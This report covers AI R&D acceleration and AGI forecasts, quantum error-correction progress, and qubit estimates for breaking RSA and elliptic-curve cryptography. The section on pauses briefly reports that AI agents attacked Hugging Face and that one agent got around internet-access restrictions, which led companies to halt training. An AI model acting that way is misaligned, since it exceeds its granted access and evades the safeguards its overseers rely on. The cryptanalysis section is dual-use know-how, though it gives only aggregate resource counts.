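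Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. To speed up AI research, a model needs to be good at coding and optimising algorithms, and it can get better at both without getting better at, say, managing a hospital ward. The automated coder could therefore arrive soon while AGI, as LEAP defines it, remains many years away.

### What the companies' records show

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or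 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

The doubling depends on how the data are analysed. METR's main estimate was 1.9, but other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. It is even harder to establish how much of the change is due to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change. Both can be right, since a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

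The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best unreleased model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold gain on 45% of the work would make the whole 1.7 times as fast, so the staff's claim is compatible with METR's estimate. At the 15% threshold, research effort doubles about every five ECI points. The loop may already have passed that threshold if the newer model is less than five points better than Mythos 5, the staff are right about their productivity, and research effort rose with it, but these conditions are all very uncertain. An earlier METR study found that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

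Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, and acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also reported no sign of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further progress. That finding matters more for the future than the doubling does, but, as the blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the analysis behind it is redacted.

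Anthropic's own claims were somewhat more cautious. According to Zvi, its report on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Naam says the company expects to reach a doubling soon. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to classify it. The figure is a share of the work, so it doesn't show how much time Claude saved.

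Naam reads OpenAI's and Google's records as showing that agents reliably complete only short research tasks. That is mainly evidence about work agents do alone, so it does little to contradict METR, which found that most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant. An assistant that often fails can still save time if its mistakes are easy to catch. The records are stronger evidence against the idea that AI will soon do the research without people. Google says AI is speeding up its work but gives no comparable figure. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, according to *2027*, on the personal blog The Random Archivist.

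### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project has built a model that uses the feedback argument to forecast dates. The model estimates when AI will automate coding, when it will match researchers' "taste" (their judgment about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing), and how fast progress will be after that. The first milestone, the automated coder, is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

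The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change shows how much the forecasting model's output depends on judgment.

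Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead therefore added two other methods in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially and apply the same arithmetic to it as to time horizons.

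Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift would reach the target in May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be November 2027. If the current uplift were only 1.2, at the top of METR's measured range, the date would be May 2029 with his original doubling time and target.

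All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters' existing views may have subconsciously biased those choices.

METR's report then led to a much larger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. The group now thinks 2027 will probably bring a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters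 also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste continues | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported staff productivity keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation of research tasks continues on trend | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
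| Full model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

These methods share much of their evidence, mainly METR's report and what Anthropic says about itself. The February date deserves the least weight because it comes from the few simulations that matched METR's estimate, in a model that had given that result a very low probability. Such a result might mean that progress is unusually fast, or that the model or the measurement is wrong. When the group also required simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, say there may be modelling errors, and have not settled why the model was wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

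### Chips, power and money

AI companies have so far increased computing very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If both rates continued, the share of the world's capacity used by the largest training runs would rise by roughly 20–50% a year. That can't go on indefinitely, so at some point training compute will have to grow more slowly or chip production will have to grow faster.

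AI chip production is hard to speed up. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them working, but three companies make nearly all of it and a new memory factory takes years to build. Data centres also need power and sites. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and companies have cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from The Economist. Investors still fund much of AI companies' spending, so if they lost confidence, research could slow before it reached any physical limit.

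The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread on his work. He argues that progress is becoming more expensive. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which began as a small part of training, so companies could expand it many times over without adding much to the total cost. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase makes the total cost 5.5 times as large. Progress has also come from letting models work longer on each problem, which customers pay for with every use. More efficient algorithms could offset these costs, so Ord's case is weaker if AI proves good at finding them.

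The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall caused by energy or chips unlikely because its curves show no flattening. This is only modestly reassuring, since a shortage of chips or power can begin before it affects test scores. A shortage would also matter more than many advocates of the feedback argument allow. If the loop strength stayed at 0.6, halving the growth of staff and computing would eventually halve the rate of progress. Progress could keep accelerating without that growth only if the loop were self-sustaining.

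### Pauses and politics

Companies can also choose to slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

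Short pauses like these delay progress by weeks, and a company can pause some work while continuing the rest. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. A company can also withhold a model from the public, as OpenAI did when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but still use it to speed up its own research. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system, so withholding a model could delay AGI by that definition while bringing the next model closer.

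A longer slowdown would probably need agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one on 12 September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had earlier argued that one company pausing alone would mainly change who leads, and had proposed a system for verifying that laboratories in several countries had slowed down. Without verification, each company has reason to suspect that the others are still training.

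### Forecasts that assume full speed

Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its documentation said the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but some forecasters assumed there would be none. It is therefore hard to tell how far the April medians account for such delays.

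A full-speed forecast answers a useful question, particularly for a government considering whether to intervene. To turn it into a forecast of what will happen, one also needs the chance of a slowdown and the chance of arrival if there is one:

P(arrival by a date) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival if slowdown)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if development continues at full speed, and a 15% chance if there is a serious slowdown. If they put the chance of a slowdown at 40%, the overall chance of arrival by that date is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 42%. The possibility of a slowdown brings the forecast below 50% without any change in the forecaster's view of the technology.

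Rapid progress and alarming incidents also make governments and companies more likely to slow AI development, so a pause is most likely under the conditions that would otherwise bring AGI soonest. Lifland and colleagues are calling for a pause.

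## How close quantum hardware is to fault tolerance

Progress toward fault-tolerant quantum computing is easier to measure than progress toward AGI. Engineers store a known state in a logical qubit, run a fixed number of correction cycles, read out the state and count how often it has changed. Then they repeat the test with a larger code. In the best machines, larger codes now clearly protect stored information better. The evidence for computation with logical qubits is weaker, and most of it comes from machines with about a hundred physical qubits.

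### The suppression factor

Each increase of two in the code distance divides the logical error rate by the suppression factor, written Λ (lambda), which is approximately the threshold divided by the physical error rate. If Λ stays the same as the code grows, a measurement at distance 7 gives a prediction for any larger odd distance d:

p_L(d) = p_L(7) / Λ^((d − 7)/2)

Physical error rates need to be well below the threshold for larger codes to help much. In simulations for *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), the surface code had a threshold of about 0.7–0.8%. At a physical error rate of 0.5%, increasing the code distance from 3 to 17 made logical errors only about 15 times rarer, while raising the number of physical qubits per logical qubit from 17 to 577. At a tenth of the threshold, the same increase in distance would make logical errors ten million times rarer.

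### What the Willow and Helios results imply

Willow is a Google chip with 105 superconducting qubits. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports that Willow's logical error rate is 0.143% per cycle at code distance 7, and that the rate falls by a factor of 2.14 (called Λ) each time the distance increases by two. To reach one error in a million cycles, the rate has to fall by a factor of 1,430. At the same Λ, that would take ten more increases, to distance 27, and 1,457 physical qubits for each logical qubit.

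Google has since lowered the distance-7 rate to 0.0772%, according to *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025). If Λ were still 2.14, reaching an error rate of one in a million would take distance 25 and 1,249 physical qubits. Nearly halving the distance-7 rate saves only one step. A higher Λ would save more, because each step would reduce the error rate by more. With a Λ of 4, even starting from the older error rate, one in a million would take distance 19 and 721 qubits.

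Helios is a 98-qubit computer that Quantinuum built from trapped barium ions. In October 2026, *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues) reported about five errors per million cycles on Helios at distance 7, and a Λ of about 12, meaning that the error rate falls about 12-fold each time the distance rises by two. The experiment used the colour code, which stores a logical qubit in (3d² + 1)/4 data qubits at distance d, or 37 at distance 7. Reaching one error in a trillion cycles requires an error rate five million times lower. At that rate of improvement, six increases in distance are almost enough and seven are sufficient, so the code needs distance 19 to 21, with 271 to 331 data qubits.

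This agrees with Quantinuum's own estimate of about 30,000 physical qubits for 100 logical ones, reported in Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. But the estimate seems to leave out the qubits that check for errors. At distance 7, Helios used 36 check qubits, for a total of 73 qubits, and the same layout at distance 21 would take 661 in total. A machine that can move its ions could use one set of check qubits for several logical qubits in turn, but its cycles would be slower.

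Quantinuum estimates that a comparable superconducting machine would need about 900,000 physical qubits. Willow's 2024 figures give a similar number, about 794,000 including check qubits. The thirtyfold difference therefore depends partly on what each figure counts, and it assumes that superconducting qubits will not improve.

### Why three code sizes are not enough

The distance-7 result for Helios is based on only 3 failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles each, but this uncertainty has a limited effect on the qubit count. At the pessimistic ends of the reported intervals, nine errors per million and a Λ of 10, the code would still need only distance 21. Errors also fell by different factors in the two steps that were averaged, about 14 from distance 3 to 5 and about 8 from 5 to 7. With so few failures, this difference may be chance. If later steps also gave a factor of 8, the code would need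 distance 23.

A more serious danger is a kind of error too rare to show up in small, short tests. Google's researchers looked for such errors with repetition codes, which protect against only one type of error and so reach large distances with few qubits. The error rate fell as expected up to about distance 15, then levelled off near one error in ten billion cycles, because about once an hour a burst of errors struck some 30 neighbouring qubits at once. The researchers did not know what caused the bursts. That floor is a hundred times too high for a target of one in a trillion. Google had already removed an earlier floor, near one in a million, by redesigning part of its qubits. It may be able to remove the new one too, but a schedule based only on the trend leaves no time to find and fix such problems.

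The formula is also only approximate in the range that engineers have tested. When Google's team deliberately added physical errors to Willow, the exponent relating logical errors to physical errors was about 80% of the predicted value. At distance 7, the formula predicts that halving the physical error rate makes logical errors 16 times rarer, but the measured exponent implies about nine times. *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (2026) finds that suppression at moderate distances can be steeper than the formula predicts, given a good enough decoder (the software that infers which errors occurred).

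The target error rate of one in a trillion per cycle is too low to measure by running a single logical qubit and counting its failures. At a few milliseconds per cycle, the qubit would fail about once a century.

### From storing information to computing with it

A quantum computer has to change the states it stores, and each operation brings chances of error beyond those of storage alone. Lavasani and colleagues ran random sequences of operations on pairs of logical qubits. At distance 5, the error rate was about 7 in 100,000 per operation, compared with 3.8 in 100,000 per cycle for storing one logical qubit. The roughly tenfold gap that New Scientist described, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), compares operations at distance 5 with storage at distance 7.

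The operations had a Λ of about 9, with an interval from 5 to 17. That estimate comes from only two code sizes, because a pair of distance-7 logical qubits would need 146 physical qubits. At distance 3, encoding lowered the error rate only slightly, from 9.5 in 10,000 for bare physical qubits to 7 in 10,000.

All these operations were Clifford gates. This family includes the CNOT gate, which flips one qubit depending on the state of another, and the single-qubit Hadamard and phase gates. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum computer needs at least one other kind, usually a small rotation called the T gate. Most designs perform a T gate by preparing a separate "magic state", testing it, and using it up, because the machine can't safely apply the gate directly to a logical qubit.

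In October 2026 Google announced that it had prepared magic states on Willow with about 40 times fewer errors, as Exame's *Google reduz erros em etapa-chave da computação quântica* (2026) reports. Their fidelity, which measures how close they are to the intended states, was about 99.99%. The procedure discards any attempt that shows signs of error, and only 8% of attempts passed. This is tolerable because a magic state holds none of the calculation's data until the machine uses it. But at that fidelity, about one T gate in ten thousand would have an error, which is too many for a calculation with millions of them.

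T gates also require fast decoding, because the machine must interpret one measurement before it can perform the next operation. Google's team decoded a distance-5 memory on a 72-qubit chip as it ran, with an average delay of 63 microseconds, for up to a million cycles. The Helios team decoded its data afterwards, though its timing tests suggest that some of its decoders could keep up. The Helios team has not yet shown that magic states improve with code distance.

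Logical gates are harder on superconducting chips, where each qubit interacts only with its neighbours. The usual method is lattice surgery, which merges the patches of qubits that hold two logical qubits, measures a joint property of the two and splits the patches again. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) used lattice surgery and related methods on a 107-qubit chip to build all three Clifford gates at distance 3 (*Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor*).

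The logical CNOT gate had a fidelity of 0.643, compared with 0.854 for the Hadamard and 0.846 for the phase gate. Pure noise would score 0.25 for the CNOT and 0.5 for the other two. These figures include errors in preparing and reading the states, so the gates themselves are somewhat better. But the chip's physical two-qubit gates fail only about 0.5% of the time, so the logical CNOT is far worse than the physical gates it is built from. The logical CNOT occupied 65 qubits for six correction cycles.

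USTC's claim to a first is also narrow. A month earlier, *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (2026) had reported operations between two surface-code qubits, and *Teleportation of Logical Qubits using Lattice Surgery with Superconducting Circuits* (2026) also lists experiments with ions and atoms. Lin and colleagues claim only to be the first to build the full set of gates from a common group of steps, with repeated error checks and without discarding runs. They next aim to show that the gates improve as the code gets larger. In their simulations, the improvement is clear once physical error rates fall to about half their present level.

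### Seventy logical qubits, or ninety-six

In July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a run of about 15 minutes with 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates. Helios can hold only one logical qubit at distance 7. The counts differ because each logical qubit in the IBM run had less protection than a distance-7 qubit.

In a revised version of the experiment, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, encoded 64 logical qubits in 76 physical ones. With so little redundancy, the checks could reveal most errors but not how to correct them, so the team discarded every run in which a check failed and kept about one in 2,600. This reduced the effective error rate of the gates about tenfold, but the number of runs needed rises exponentially with the length of the calculation. At the same error rates, a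 circuit twice as large would leave about one run in seven million. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection can't be scaled up indefinitely.

IBM also claimed that the July calculation was beyond the practical reach of ordinary computers. Other researchers soon computed the output probabilities classically, and the team rearranged the qubits from a line into a ring to make the problem harder. In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues reproduced the ring version on eight graphics processors (*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, 2026). Their calculation took 864 seconds, compared with 870 on IBM's machine, and had a guaranteed fidelity of 0.908 rather than 0.349. The verification method had made the problem easier because T gates could go only where the error checks would not detect them. Those places were mostly near the end of the circuit,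 where T gates add little to the classical computation. The experiment remains good evidence for error detection, but it no longer supports the claim of quantum advantage.

Harvard, MIT and QuEra, a company that builds neutral-atom machines, demonstrated 96 logical qubits, but that number alone doesn't put their demonstration ahead of IBM's with 70 or Helios's with one. The count depends partly on the code distance, and Helios ran six logical qubits at once when the distance was 3.

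### Superconducting circuits, ions and atoms

| | Superconducting circuits | Trapped ions | Neutral atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a microsecond per correction cycle on Willow | Probably a few milliseconds on Helios | Slower than superconducting circuits |
| Connections | Usually fixed, between neighbours | Any pair, by moving ions | Flexible, by moving atoms with lasers |
| Difficulty in scaling | Wiring, cooling and calibrating many more qubits | Moving many ions quickly without adding errors | Replacing lost atoms and controlling large arrays |

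The superconducting chip Willow completes an error-correction cycle in 1.1 microseconds. The ion computer Helios probably takes a few milliseconds, since Lavasani and colleagues say their neural-network decoders process each cycle in 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds, about ten times faster than Helios produces the data. At these speeds, a million cycles would take about a second on Willow and about an hour on Helios. Martiel and colleagues report that IBM's superconducting machine was faster than ion or neutral-atom machines even after losing nearly all its runs. A superconducting computer may therefore finish before an ion computer even if it needs more qubits.

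Ions and atoms are easier to connect because they can be moved freely. On Helios, a logical CNOT consists of physical CNOTs between matching qubits in the two codes, with no lattice surgery. Free movement also makes more compact codes practical. In September 2026, Quantinuum used one called Helix, which needs only 10 physical qubits per logical qubit (Quantinuum, 2026). However, its errors were about ten times as frequent as those of the colour code.

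However, errors that arise while ions wait, mostly because of transport, account for an estimated 36% of what limits Helios's suppression factor, and two-qubit gates account for 43%. Ions can also leak, or slip out of the two states that represent 0 and 1 into one of six others. The Helios team used laser pulses to push them back, which reduced logical errors fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5 compared with a circuit-based remedy alone. Progress in this field often comes from a single fix like this, which makes it hard to forecast from a smooth trend.

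The best control settings for superconducting chips drift, and operators normally stop to recalibrate, which is unworkable for a calculation that lasts days. Google's researchers trained a machine-learning system to adjust more than a thousand settings on the Willow chip using the results of its error-correction checks. When they deliberately introduced drift, the system made the logical error rate up to 3.5 times steadier. But they made the adjustments between short runs, and have only simulated making them during a long calculation.

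### Company targets for 2029

Quantinuum expects its first universal fault-tolerant computer, Apollo, to be available by 2029 and says its Helios machine already has the accuracy Apollo needs. IBM announced in 2025 that it aimed to deliver Starling in 2029, a machine that would run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits. Google said in 2021 that it wanted a useful error-corrected computer by 2029. QuEra's January 2024 roadmap set a target of 100 logical qubits in 2026. These are all targets set by companies that need investors and customers, and whether companies have met such targets before is a separate question.

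The most obvious remaining step is to build larger machines. Going from Helios's 98 qubits to 30,000 by the end of 2029 would mean doubling the number about every four and a half months. Companies also have to produce magic states in bulk, decode many logical qubits at once, and show that logical gates, including T gates, keep improving as codes get larger. Then one machine has to do all of this for hours or days. Dave Hayes of Quantinuum told Live Science that there was "still substantial engineering ahead".

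Independent researchers mostly regard the Helios result as real progress, but still far from fault tolerance. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories said in Quantinuum's release that a scaled-up version could be reliable enough for useful work with fewer than a million physical qubits. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech questioned whether errors would stay as rare in more complex operations. Thomas Wong of Creighton University pointed out that known useful applications need about 100 logical qubits, while Helios has 98 physical ones.

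### Could scaling fail altogether?

A few scientists doubt that large quantum computers will ever work. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argues that nobody can control their many continuously varying amplitudes precisely enough. Error correction is designed to avoid the need for such precision. Each check turns a small continuous disturbance into either no error or a definite error that the machine can correct. The falling error rates on Willow and Helios show that this works, at least for a few dozen qubits at a time.

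The mathematician Gil Kalai raises a more difficult objection. He argues that errors in large quantum systems will be correlated, striking many qubits together and defeating codes designed for scattered faults. The Helios data are some evidence against this, because errors in one cycle were correlated only with those in the same and adjacent cycles. But correlated errors made up an estimated 17% of the error budget on Google's 72-qubit chip, and *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* predicts that they will matter more as other errors become rarer. The hourly bursts are also the kind of event Kalai has in mind, although a few bursts with an unknown cause are weak evidence for a general law.

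A test with one or two logical qubits can't show whether correlations will grow in a machine with thousands. Repeating the suppression measurements on ten times as many qubits, with many logical qubits working together, would provide much better evidence. Kalai's objection would be hard to maintain if Λ stayed near its present value. If Λ fell steadily as the machine grew, the estimates of 300 or 1,457 physical qubits per logical qubit would be far too low.

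## How large a quantum computer must be to break encryption

Today's quantum computers are far too small to break the encryption in common use, but engineers can calculate what a large enough one would need. To make a resource estimate, they use a detailed plan of the attack to calculate the number of physical qubits and the running time. Between 2019 and 2025, the best-known estimate for factoring a 2048-bit RSA number fell from 20 million physical qubits to under one million, with the same assumed hardware. Some 2026 estimates are much lower, mostly because they assume different hardware.

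### How to build a resource estimate

The first step is to write Shor's algorithm as a circuit and count its logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit only if two others are both 1, and quantum arithmetic needs many of them, for example to carry digits in addition. Each one uses up magic states, so Toffoli gates account for most of the running time. The circuit in Gidney (2025), *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, has 1,399 logical qubits and about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates.

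The size of the circuit determines how rare logical errors must be. A machine that runs for a week, with a correction cycle every microsecond, completes about 600 billion cycles. With 1,399 logical qubits, there are nearly 10¹⁵ chances for an error to spoil the result, so the logical error rate must be about one in 10¹⁵ per qubit per cycle, or lower.

The logical error rate in turn determines the code distance. Suppose that physical qubits have an error rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 1% and the constant A in the surface-code formula is 0.1. Reaching a logical error rate of one in 10¹⁵ then requires a distance of 27, or 1,457 physical qubits for each logical qubit, and about two million physical qubits for all 1,399 logical ones. The machine also needs space for moving information around and for factories that produce magic states. Gidney's total is still below one million because he stores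 idle logical qubits more compactly.

The running time depends on how quickly the machine can perform Toffoli gates one after another. If the control system takes 10 microseconds to decode a measurement and respond (its reaction time), 6.5 billion Toffoli gates in sequence take at least 18 hours. A machine with few magic-state factories takes longer because it has to wait for magic states.

All these steps depend on the assumed hardware. Gidney assumes a flat grid of qubits that interact only with their neighbours, an error rate of 0.1% for every gate, a one-microsecond cycle and a 10-microsecond reaction time. The error rate strongly affects the number of qubits needed. With Willow's suppression factor of 2.14, instead of the ten used above, achieving one error in 10¹⁵ cycles would require a code distance of 81, and the 1,399 logical qubits would need about 18 million physical qubits instead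 of two million.

### From 20 million qubits to under one million

The 2019 estimate of 20 million qubits and eight hours comes from Gidney and Ekerå's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*. They list earlier estimates of a billion qubits in 2012 and 170 million in 2019, which used the same error rate but different assumptions about speed. Much of their improvement came from better arithmetic. They used tables of precomputed values to combine several multiplications into one, and a variant of Shor's algorithm that needs about a quarter fewer multiplications. They warn that their figures are only ballpark estimates with large systematic uncertainties.

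The 2019 circuit needed about 6,200 logical qubits, roughly three for every bit of the number. Researchers had long assumed that at least one per bit was necessary, because the computer seemed to need room for intermediate results as long as the number itself. In 2024, Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a method that needs fewer. It replaces one long calculation with thousands of short ones, each of which keeps only the remainder after division by a small prime. Together, the remainders determine the long result. The computer adds up their contributions one at a time and keeps only the leading digits of the total. Rounding errors stay small because they only add up, instead of growing at every later step as they would in a chain of multiplications. Shor's algorithm still works because it can find a repeating pattern in approximate values.

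This method saved qubits but needed about two trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney reduced that number more than a hundredfold, which made the method practical.

Between 2019 and 2025, the new algorithm cut the number of logical qubits by a factor of about 4.4. The number of physical qubits per logical qubit, counting the whole machine, fell from about 3,200 to about 700, a factor of 4.5. Better error correction accounts for much of this second reduction. Gidney stored idle qubits more compactly and used magic-state cultivation, which takes less space than the older factories because it improves a magic state gradually inside a small patch. But he also saved qubits by using fewer factories, which lengthened the running time.

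The 2025 estimate shows that a much smaller machine could break RSA if it ran for longer. Total machine time hardly changed, from 6.7 million qubit-days (twenty million qubits for eight hours) to 7 million (one million qubits for a week). The smaller size matters for forecasting dates because the first machine able to break RSA will probably be as small as its builders can make it. The first attacks may therefore be slow and expensive, and attackers would have to choose their targets carefully.

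### Elliptic curves and the withheld circuits

Elliptic-curve keys are shorter than RSA keys and easier for a quantum computer to break. In March 2026 Google published an estimate of the resources needed to break the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*). It describes two circuits, one needing at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. On hardware like that assumed in Gidney's estimate, either circuit would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits.

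Breaking an elliptic-curve key takes about as many logical qubits as breaking RSA, but 70 to 90 times fewer Toffoli gates. Google allows 15 microseconds for each gate, so the attack takes about 18 minutes with the smaller gate count and 23 with the larger. If the machine does half the work before it receives the public key, the remaining time is 9 or 12 minutes. A superconducting machine built to factor RSA numbers in a week could therefore break many elliptic-curve keys a day.

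Babbush and colleagues at Google did not publish the circuits. The team had previously released its methods in full, but it now thinks detailed designs could help attackers. It still published the totals because people who overestimate how large a computer an attack requires may put off replacing their encryption. If other groups adopt the same policy, the best private estimates may be well below the best public ones.

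To support the totals, Google released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without seeing the information behind it. The claim was that the researchers had a circuit of the stated size that performed the main step of the attack correctly on about 9,000 random inputs. The proof does not cover the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits, which depends on the assumed hardware.

Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof that appeared to show an even better circuit and passed Google's own check, as described in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. The forgery exploited mistakes in Google's software and involved no advance in quantum computing. Google has since fixed the software, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims are unaffected. The forgery isn't evidence that Google's circuits don't exist, but it shows that anyone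 relying on such a proof has to trust the software as well as the mathematics.

### Fewer qubits on different hardware

The surface code needs so many physical qubits partly because each patch holds only one logical qubit. Quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes store many logical qubits in one block, but they need connections between distant qubits, which most superconducting chips don't have.

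*The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) uses a code of distance 24 that stores 16 logical qubits in 1,020 physical qubits, including those that check for errors. That is about 64 physical qubits for each logical qubit, compared with 1,249 for a surface code of distance 25. Webster and colleagues, who work at the company Iceberg Quantum, estimate that at the error rate and speed Gidney assumes, 94,000 physical qubits could factor a 2048-bit number within a month, and 135,000 could do it in a week.

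These figures are for fast hardware. With a cycle of one millisecond, which is more typical of ions and atoms, finishing within a month would take 9.5 million qubits. A lower error rate of 0.01%, which Webster and colleagues consider typical of trapped ions, would reduce that to 2.7 million.

Babbush and colleagues point out that Pinnacle would need each qubit to connect to ten others, in a layout too tangled for a flat chip, and they think a simple grid of 500,000 qubits is probably easier to build. Google makes chips with simple grids, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the technical objection is reasonable. Webster and colleagues simulated logical operations only up to distance 10 and extrapolated to 24. They also defer work on a decoder fast enough to keep up with the machine. But their method is public, so another researcher was able to find an error in the first version,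 which they have corrected. Outsiders can't check Google's elliptic-curve circuits this way.

Neutral atoms are better suited to such codes because they can be moved. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), at Caltech and the company Oratomic, use blocks that each hold more than a thousand logical qubits, with only three or four data qubits per logical qubit, in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. Their smallest design has 9,739 atoms, and a somewhat faster one has 11,961.

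Using so few atoms makes the computation slow. In the 11,961-atom design, a Toffoli gate takes about 250 correction cycles. At a millisecond per cycle, the 90 million gates in Google's smaller circuit would take 264 days. By the same arithmetic, the 9,739-atom machine would take about two and a half years to break one elliptic-curve key, and a 13,255-atom version would take about 27 years to factor a 2048-bit number with Gidney's circuit.

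Larger machines could perform many gates at once. Cain and colleagues estimate that a machine with about 26,000 atoms could break an elliptic-curve key in 10 days, and one with about 102,000 could factor a 2048-bit RSA number in 97 days. They call these figures preliminary. The faster designs use codes that the team had not yet published. They also assume that more than a hundred operations of a certain kind can run at once, while simulations have tested about ten at a time.

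Even the slower designs go well beyond what experimenters have done. They assume a one-millisecond cycle, while a recent experiment on a smaller system took several milliseconds. At three milliseconds, the 264-day calculation would take more than two years. Experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but have not computed with them, and have used at most about 500 for fault-tolerant processing. The machine would also have to replace lost atoms continuously for months without disturbing the calculation.

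| Estimate | Target | Hardware | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 2048-bit RSA | Flat grid, 1-microsecond cycle | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney | 2048-bit RSA | Flat grid, 1-microsecond cycle | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Webster and colleagues | 2048-bit RSA | Longer connections, 1-microsecond cycle | 94,000 | Within a month |
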